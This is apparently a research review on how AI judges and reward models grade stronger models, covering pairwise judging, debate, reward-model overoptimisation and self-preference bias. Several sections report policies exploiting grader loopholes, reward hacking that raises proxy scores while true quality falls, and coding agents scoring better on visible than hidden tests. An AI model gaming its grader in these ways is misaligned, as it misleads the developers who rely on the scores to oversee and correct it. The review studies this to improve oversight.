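| Field | Pairwise judging | Absolute scoring | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Coding | 0.14 | 1.41 | 2.14 |
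| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| All fields | 0.26 | 1.01 | 1.37 |

The typical error was about half a unit on the capability scale for pairwise judging and a full unit for absolute scoring. Pairwise judging beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through long tasks and leave more evidence of how they did so.

Many of the new models were more capable than the judge. For coding in early 2026, the judge was Kimi K2 Thinking, with an estimated capability of 1.07. Six of the eight new models had higher estimates, up to 1.91 for GLM-5.1, but the mean squared error was only 0.11. Pairwise judging also beat the baseline on coding for six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge could not see their reasoning.

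Pairwise comparison helps because it gives the judge a reference point. In the physics example, Kimi K2 Thinking gave both answers 6 out of 10 when it scored them separately, even though the two models were far apart in capability. When it saw the answers together, it picked the right model in both orders. A judge that scores one answer has to map it onto a scale such as "on par with the top 1% of all humans", and it may use that scale crudely. Comparisons with models of known capability avoid this, but judging one half-year's models that way cost $55 to $105, against $2 to $7 for absolute scoring.

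Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, similarly argue that comparisons should survive model upgrades because they are less sensitive than scores to changes in a judge's scale. They did not test this by changing the judge, but they did have GPT-5-mini, a small model, make 20,000 pairwise comparisons among 1,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An accepted paper ranked above a rejected one 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The ranking was less useful for finding papers close to the acceptance threshold. Of the 30% of papers it placed nearest the threshold, 41% were among the 30% that human reviewers placed nearest, compared with the 30% expected by chance. The human decisions are themselves noisy, so these figures probably understate GPT-5-mini's ability.

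### Where the ranking breaks down

In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, pairwise error grew with the time between the references and the new models, but not with how far the new models surpassed the strongest reference. For science questions, the error in predicting early-2026 models was 0.25 with references and a judge from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. The researchers also used newer references to predict older models. The error was 0.14 at a distance of one half-year and 0.59 at two, and the direction of prediction made no significant difference. This suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of the error, as it did for fine-tuned judges on newer answers.

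The worst failure in mathematics came in early 2025, when reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, first entered the test. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, was a conventional model from late 2024. Its mean squared error was 0.24 on three new conventional models and 6.20 on five reasoning models, whose capabilities it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding their reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error. All five reasoning models were also much more capable than the judge, so the error could come from the capability gap, the unfamiliar way of working, or both.

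These results concern the ranking of models, which is much easier than grading single answers. A judge that picks the better model in only 60% of comparisons will still prefer it in a majority of 100 independent comparisons about 97% of the time. But a filter or training reward acts on each verdict, and 40% of them would still be wrong. Averaging also cannot remove a consistent bias. In at least two of the researchers' tests, predictions got worse as the judge read more answers.

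The experiment also never gave the judge a wrong answer, so the judge's success is no evidence that it would have caught one. The signal was weaker on the easiest questions. When the test was restricted to questions that every reference and new model had answered correctly, pairwise error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error, and in science it was higher than the baseline's.

### Do older judges agree with newer ones?

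An older judge may rank models much as a newer one does. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of magistrate-level legal tasks, used GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges. It measured their agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The lowest value for any pair of judges was 0.897, meaning that the two judges put about 95% of model pairs in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed more closely with GPT-5.1 (0.945) than with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.897). This agreement does not rule out mistakes that the judges share.

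In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (May 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues tried to test whether AI judges agree because they share mistakes. If the cause is training on similar data at a similar time, agreement should drop sharply for judges from an earlier period. The researchers had five OpenAI models, released between April 2024 and April 2025, re-score 30 emotional-support conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already scored. Rank correlations with Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 0.37 to 0.62 and rose smoothly with the judges' capability, with no jump between release periods. The most capable of the five, GPT-4.1, agreed with Sonnet 4.6 about as well as newer judges from other companies did.

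The paper says the oldest judge was released 17 months before Sonnet 4.6, which it dates to September 2025. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that month, so the real gap is probably longer. More seriously, capability and release date largely rose together among these five judges, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. With 30 conversations, a correlation of 0.37 is also compatible with a true value anywhere between about zero and 0.6. The smooth rise is evidence against a sharp break between periods, but weak evidence that capability is the cause. It shows that more capable judges agreed more with Sonnet 4.6, but they were not necessarily more accurate.

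### Reference answers

A judge seems to need much less knowledge of its own when the prompt includes the correct answer. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on scoring answers against known correct ones and compared their scores with those of human graders. Two older open-weight models, Llama 3 70B (0.880) and Mixtral 8x22B (0.879), correlated best with the human scores. Mistral NeMo, with only 12 billion parameters, came 17th at 0.842.

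Longer answers need longer references. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has three open-weight judges each read the case, a reference solution and a model's essay. The final grade is the median of their scores, which limits the influence of one harsh or lenient judge. In earlier research on German exam scripts, the pooled scores of three judges agreed with expert marks more closely than the best single judge's scores did. The October 2026 saturation study found little benefit from pooling overall, although pooling reduced the error in two of the cases where a single judge had done badly in mathematics.

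Someone has to supply the reference answer, which gets harder as questions approach the limits of what people and older models can solve. Lin and colleagues tested having the judge answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference. This raised the partial correlation between answering and judging by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it improved judging once the judge could answer more than half of the questions correctly. Below that level, ordinary step-by-step judging worked better.

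This method works poorly when the judge is weaker than the policy. Suppose the judge answers 60% of questions correctly and approves an answer only if it matches its own. Suppose also that the two models' errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer. If the policy is right 40% of the time, the judge's verdicts are right 84% of the time. If a successor policy is right 90% of the time, the verdicts are right only 64% of the time, because the judge rejects every correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself, including questions the successor has newly learned to answer.

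### Tools, rubrics and debate

Tools can supply an ability that the judge lacks. A judge with code execution can run a program instead of tracing it step by step, and one with a search engine can look up the year of a treaty. But the judge still has to decide what to check, and searching for the claims in a report will not reveal what the report left out.

A detailed rubric helps only if the judge can apply it. Huang and colleagues rewrote their scoring instructions so that judges could count specific features of a conversation instead of forming an overall impression. This reduced disagreement between strong judges by 85%, but barely changed the scores from a weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded that rewording the rubric will not fix a weak judge's remaining errors and that a more capable judge is needed.

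Debate uses strong models to help a weak judge. Two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one after reading the exchange. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. The hope is that a judge can recognise a flaw in an argument when an opponent points it out, even if the judge could not find the flaw alone. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions that model. In most experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agrees with the consultant will be right only 50% of the time.

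Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy with language models in every role. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Debate also helped judges do better than they did alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, because the debaters could show it the relevant passages. On other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave a judge moderately weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not found the strong evidence for debate that they were looking for, but they remained optimistic, partly because judges did somewhat better with stronger debaters.

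Debate therefore helps most when the judge lacks information the debaters have. If the judge cannot follow a mathematical argument, it may not be able to follow the rebuttal either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews these experiments and similar ones with human judges, and reports the same advantage of debate over consultancy. In consultancy, many of the human judges' errors occurred because consultants obscured the relevant evidence. Some mathematical analyses of debate and of questioning a single model guarantee protection against a dishonest model, but the human's role in them differs from deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

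## Why do a grader's errors grow when a model is trained against it?

Training against a grader makes its errors worse because training favours the highest-scoring answers, which include the ones the grader overrates most. This happens even if the grader doesn't change, and it is in addition to the accuracy that graders lose on newer models' answers.

### Atari games with a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each under two seconds long, and a reward model learned from these comparisons which play to reward. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points, so the researchers could check the reward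 model against the true score. The agent and the reward model trained together, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run.

The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made the task easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside their reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. There, the predicted reward climbed steeply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

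Agents sometimes found such loopholes during joint training too, especially when the labels were noisy, and their scores dropped for a while. The annotator then saw the bad behaviour in new clips and marked it down, and the reward model stopped rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. A developer who trains a new policy against last year's reward model without collecting new labels has also frozen the feedback.

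### How selection finds the errors

Part of the effect needs nothing more than random error. Suppose a grader's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error that is unrelated to quality and averages zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what a high score then implies. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, and both are measured from their averages:

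expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the grader's error has a variance of 0.25, quality accounts for a fraction 0.8 of the variance in scores. An answer that scores 1 point above average then has an expected quality of 0.8, so the grader overrates it by 0.2 on average. An answer that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality of 2.4, so the grader overrates it by 0.6. Selecting answers that score 3 points above average instead of 1 therefore triples the expected error on the selected answers, even though the average error across all answers is still zero.

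In this simple case, more selection still improves the answers, but by less than the scores suggest. In experiments, however, quality can fall as the score rises, so there must be another cause as well. Gao and colleagues think the main one is that training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then keep adding words long after they stop helping.

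A grading error that raises a poor answer's score can slow training even if the best answer still scores higher. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), this can happen if the poor answer merely scores above the policy's current average. For example, if the policy's answers average a score of 2, the best answer scores 6 and a poor answer scores 5, the policy may stall near the poor answer on its way to the best one.

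*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training can reinforce a flawed pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. The paper describes an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted flawed answers at high rates in fixed tests, but a policy trained against it did not exploit that weakness. The policy did exploit a more accurate judge fine-tuned from the same model. Testing a grader on a fixed set of bad answers therefore doesn't reveal which of its errors a policy will find. A successor model produces different answers than its predecessor, so it may trigger errors that its predecessor never did.

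### The curves Gao and colleagues fitted

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human labels for all of them would cost too much. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

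They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved the policy, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling this divergence depends only on n. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold reward R, set to zero at the start, followed two different formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

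reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast true quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the grader's errors reduce that improvement. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also commonly written as β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at n = 60,000.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of 0.9 at d = 1, close to the 1 that a grader without errors of this kind would give. The gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, half of the 5 it would have reached at its initial slope. It falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than before optimisation. In general, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

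These coefficients simplify the arithmetic, but they describe a very good grader. A best-of-n search would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5. With β at 0.4, the peak is at d = 1.25, which takes only 12 answers.

The same coefficients produce a very different curve in the reinforcement learning formula. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward would not peak until d was about 8,100. With β = 0.5, it peaks at about 1.4 when d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They also found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

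Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt are much messier. Gao and colleagues show which of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy's answers a 12-million-parameter proxy chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

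| Answers sampled (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

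With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked the right one. With thirty, it scored a different answer higher, and with a hundred, it picked the tornado answer. The last row shows a limit of the method, since the gold model scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer. The experiment measures how far one reward model drifts from another, so it misses errors that both share or that human labellers would make.

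### How much optimisation do the preference pairs allow?

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs. With fewer than about 2,000, their proxies did little better than chance, and beyond that more data gave a higher gold reward. But they did not find as clean a law for data as for reward model size. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, also found more exploitation when the proxy had less data. In some cases the gold reward fell from the start of best-of-n selection.

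In September 2026 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing law. It limits how much better than the starting policy any policy can do, given M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of true quality among the possible answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

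The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments, both of which model the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. The first limit comes from the KL budget. A policy with a budget of K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K random answers, and the best of that many draws is at most about σ√(2K) above the average. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt at hand, and nothing in the data distinguishes any other answer from an average one. A policy can therefore at best choose the best of those 2pM answers, and the same rule for the best of many draws limits how far above the average that answer can be.

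Moving the policy further therefore gains nothing once the KL divergence K passes log(pM). Suppose p is 0.001. With 100,000 comparisons, the data allow a KL divergence of about 5.3 and a gain of about 3.3σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise these to 7.6 and 3.9σ, an improvement only about 20% larger. Doubling the comparisons adds 0.69 to the allowed KL divergence, which lets a developer double n in best-of-n sampling.

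To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached, for n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. When noise reversed a third of the labels, the log M curve did slightly better than the √(log M) curve for this proxy. The fits of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract cover only error-free labels, and with noise the fits ranged from about 95% to 96%. Slow, logarithmic growth is well supported, but the square root is less certain.

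The law describes the height of the peak better than the fall after it. The theory assumes that the grader makes the best possible use of its data, and such a grader could stop improving a policy but would never make it worse. The fall comes from the errors real reward models make on answers far from their training data, which the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy, but selected or reweighted answers from a single 4-billion-parameter model.

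Nobody has tested the law on a successor model. The quantity p reflects how many of the old comparisons are relevant to a new prompt, which suggests that the safe KL budget would shrink if a new policy wrote very differently. If only a tenth of the old pairs were still informative, the formula would lower the budget by about 2.3, as much as if the developer had discarded nine-tenths of the labels.

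### Does a larger policy exploit the grader more?

A stronger policy might also be better at finding a grader's flaws. Gao and colleagues tested this directly, so their experiment is the most relevant early evidence on stronger successors. They optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, each against a proxy of 12 million parameters. They repeated the test with a proxy of 3 billion parameters and saw similar results.

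The larger policy gave better answers from the start and gained less from the optimisation. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures how far a policy is exploiting the proxy, was also almost the same for both. The larger policy moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of training steps, so it didn't reach the peak sooner. Gao and colleagues had expected the opposite. One explanation they offer treats the starting policy as a set of prior beliefs and the reward as evidence. A larger policy begins with better beliefs, but the evidence changes them no faster.

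If this held for every successor, a developer could keep an old grader and the old KL budget without increasing exploitation, though each successor would learn less from the grader.

According to a footnote in the paper, one finding from the experiments on data contradicts other internal OpenAI findings and might be an artefact of the set-up. That finding is that larger reward models need about as many comparisons as small ones, roughly 2,000, before they improve on chance. The footnote does not apply to this result about policy size.

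The policy-size result also has weaknesses. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and called their exploration brief. The larger policy was no bigger than the gold model, so the experiment had little chance of revealing tricks that only a stronger model could find or only a stronger grader could detect. The paper says the reward models were trained on answers from "the policy" but doesn't specify which one. If each policy had a reward model trained on its own answers, the test left out the change in answers that a grader faces when it grades a successor.

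The researchers also assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and wrote that their laws might not hold for models that could. Later work has still relied on the result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites it in support of using a small policy. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), goes further and lists larger policies among the ways to reduce overoptimisation, since they can raise the reward while moving less far from their starting point.

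### Newer policies against a fixed grader

The closest recent match to the 2022 finding comes from medical questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using the small model GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. All three policies ended with similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, while a separate reference panel scored the larger policies higher. But the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

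The panel's consensus score peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy, step 200 for the middle one and step 400 for the largest, so the largest peaked last. Overoptimisation was also mild, since a developer who trusted GPT-4o-mini and kept the policy from the end of training would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the consensus score.

The result was different for creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed AI judge with 4 billion. The judge came in two versions, one that reasoned before its verdict and one that gave only the verdict. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the preferred story more likely. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and had learned to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes.

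Against the judge that reasoned, larger policies went wrong sooner. The two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of the run, about 460 steps in. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130, although its peak was the highest. The fall after the peak was large. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The ratings use the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times in eleven. The two judges' scales are separate, so only the directions compare.)

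When trained against the judge that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, and the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450. Whether a larger policy's gold rating began to fall sooner therefore depended on the judge, even though both judges had the same number of parameters.

These runs don't flatly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than after equal numbers of steps. If the larger policy simply moved further with each step, it would peak after fewer steps but not at a smaller KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues trained each combination only once, and they doubt that their KL records are precise enough to settle the matter. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as the fixed judges, so it may have favoured policies trained by a judge like itself. When a different judge compared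 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training, the verdict-only side won 42, which is no evidence either way. A high gold rating also doesn't guarantee good writing. In one group of runs, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy opened with the same line.

The experiment shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how good a policy it will train. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size, yet they trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. Judge size mattered more consistently. The 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,719 when trained with a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, compared with 1,488 when trained with a judge of its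 own size.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the judge's capability from that of the gap between judge and policy. Within one model family, exploitation tended to start faster with weaker judges. Comparisons between two policy sizes gave mixed results, and the paper notes that two sizes can't rule out a threshold beyond which larger policies exploit a judge much more. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports such a threshold in one coding environment, where visible exploitation appeared only in models large enough to predict, when asked directly, what the evaluator would accept. This is close to the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for, and it is the best reason not to extend their result to today's policies.

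Other studies find that stronger models cheat less. On *SpecBench* (2026), where coding agents can see only some of the tests, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests was smaller for models with better general knowledge, though never zero. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that increasing a policy to 32 billion parameters reduced exploitation, but the rate was still 11.9% with the better of two reward designs. A more capable model can often do the task properly, so it needs loopholes less, but that advantage would disappear on tasks beyond its ability.

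Comparisons between finished models also don't separate the effect of size from the effect of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion about scale from them. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The two models differ in training but not in size, so a successor of the same size as its predecessor can still exploit an old grader's loopholes much more often.

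*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a sufficiently capable agent will do disastrously badly if it maximises a proxy that carries only limited information about the true goal. It also proves that a proxy with the same limited information can improve results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A reward model that served one generation well could therefore harm a later one, even if the reward model stays the same. The theorem doesn't specify the capability level at which this happens, and the policies trained in the medical and creative-writing experiments, at 32 billion parameters or fewer, may be well below it.

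## Should a reward model be built from the model it will grade?

A reward model built from the policy shares the policy's knowledge, which should help it tell true statements from invented ones. It also shares the policy's mistakes, which a grader is supposed to catch. The evidence supports choosing a grader with at least as much knowledge as the policy, but it doesn't specifically support choosing a copy of the policy. Checks by AI judges help models from other families more than models from the judges' own family.

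### Turning a policy into a grader

A language model's last layer converts its internal state into one number for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and these numbers determine the next token. To make a reward model, a developer copies a checkpoint (a saved version) of the policy and replaces this layer with one that outputs a single score. The developer then trains the copy on preference pairs.

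The new layer is a tiny part of the network. If the internal state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the old layer has about 131 million parameters and the new one has 4,096. The copy keeps the facts and languages the policy has learned, but training has to teach it which features of an answer should raise the score.

A reward model can start from a pretrained checkpoint or a fine-tuned one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models started from different stages of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Every fine-tuned checkpoint beat the pretrained one, and Meta's instruction-tuned version did best. Skills gained in fine-tuning seemed to carry over to the reward model. This favours starting from a recent, fine-tuned checkpoint, whether or not it is a checkpoint of the policy.

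### The argument from shared knowledge

Meta started the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models from checkpoints of the chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that this gives the reward model the same information as the chat model, and that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations (confident false statements). They offer this as a reason for the design, not as an experimental result.

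Suppose a user asks when a village railway station closed. The policy learned from a local history page that it closed in 1964, but it gives that date in one answer and 1958 in another. A reward model copied from the policy was trained on the same page, so it may score the 1964 answer higher. A reward model that was never trained on the page can't tell which date is right, so it scores the better-written answer higher.

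Training can turn this ignorance into a habit of inventing dates. Suppose labellers look up the facts and prefer a specific date to "I don't know" when the date is right, but prefer "I don't know" when it is wrong. If 70% of the dates in the preference pairs are right, a grader that can't tell which ones are right does best by predicting that a date wins 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it then scores any date log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than "I don't know". A policy trained against this grader therefore gets about 0.85 more reward for guessing a date than for saying "I don't know".

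This is an argument against graders that know less than the policy, such as a much smaller model or a copy of last year's policy. It doesn't require the grader and the policy to share a checkpoint, since a grader that knows more than the policy would also recognise 1958 as wrong. The current policy is a convenient model that knows enough.

A model may also approve a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. Even strong judges often did this in experiments by Lin and colleagues. Those judges worked from a prompt alone, and training a reward model on labelled pairs might reduce such errors.

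Meta's own procedure may have created a mismatch between its smaller chat models and the answers they were trained on. Meta used the reward model to select the best of several answers from its 70-billion-parameter chat model, then fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected answers. The smaller models may therefore have learned to state facts that only the larger one knew. Touvron and colleagues left the effects of this step for later research.

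A year earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had made the opposite choice for InstructGPT, using small reward models to save computing power and keep training stable. The largest policy had about 29 times as many parameters as its grader, so it had probably learned many facts the grader hadn't. This gap may have mattered less because their customers mostly wanted open-ended writing or brainstorming, where obscure facts seldom decide which answer is better.

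### Comparing related and unrelated graders

A clean test would train two reward models of the same size on the same preference pairs, one starting from the policy's checkpoint and one from another model, and then train the policy against each. The closest existing comparisons also vary something other than the reward model's starting checkpoint.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained the policy Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against several reward models. Two came from the same developer: Skywork-Reward-8B, built from the same Llama model as the policy, and a 27-billion-parameter model built from Google's Gemma. Across seven benchmarks, the policy trained with the Llama-based grader scored higher than the one trained with the Gemma-based grader on three, lower on three and the same on one. Because the Llama-based grader did about as well as one three times its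 size, this could mean that sharing a base model with the policy helps, but the differences were small and the two graders also differ in architecture. Training with either grader lowered the policy's score on two benchmarks. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter reward model, pretrained specifically for grading, gave better results than both on all seven.

The best grader may also depend on the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained several policies against a set of public reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest gain in true quality varied from policy to policy. So a developer can't choose a grader from a general ranking alone, or assume that one related to the policy will be best.

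A grader's training on preference data can matter more than the model it was built from. Raychev and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter policies against AI judges of the same size, some trained on preference data and some used off the shelf. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy's gold rating peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge again produced the higher peak, but its policy then declined and finished at 501, below the 542 reached with the off-the-shelf judge.

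Meta's results similarly suggest that training on preference data can matter more than general ability. On pairs labelled for helpfulness, Meta's reward model agreed with the labellers 63.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4, a more capable model that was prompted rather than trained on Meta's labels. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of training from the effect of the starting model.

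### When the grader makes the same mistakes

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how well 37 language models check their own solutions, those of other models in their family and those of models from other families. Each model acted as a solver, answering questions from nine benchmarks, and as a verifier, marking answers as correct or incorrect. The benchmarks included mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions.

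The researchers measured what a verifier adds when a solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 correct ones and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted answers are correct, 17 points more than without the verifier. If the verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the solver and accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 6 points.

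Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from the same family, and largest across families. The gains also shrank as the solver's and verifier's solutions became more similar. Better solvers approved more wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Part of the difference may come from the solvers' accuracy, because a solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. When the most capable models check themselves, the solver is very accurate, but when they check other families, it is usually weaker. Some models also check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model may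 then add little, even if the model can spot its own errors.

Self-checking can still help. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) found that models usually did better when choosing among several candidate answers than when answering once, including when the candidates were their own. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that a verifier from another family usually adds more. Neither study trained reward models from these checkpoints, so both are indirect evidence about graders used in training.

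### Preference for familiar answers

Judges may also rate an answer higher because it resembles their own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by themselves, each other and people. All three favoured their own summaries. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary over GPT-3.5's with 70% confidence, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own over GPT-4's with 60%, the two add up to 130% rather than 100%, so something other than quality must be influencing at least one of them.

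In one study, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were fine-tuned to recognise their own writing, their preference for it rose as they got better at recognising it. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the bias extends to other models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity from the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

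similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly, they agree by chance on 25% because both are right and on about 3% because they pick the same wrong option, for a total of about 28%. If they actually agree on 55%, their similarity is (0.55 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28), or about 0.38. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

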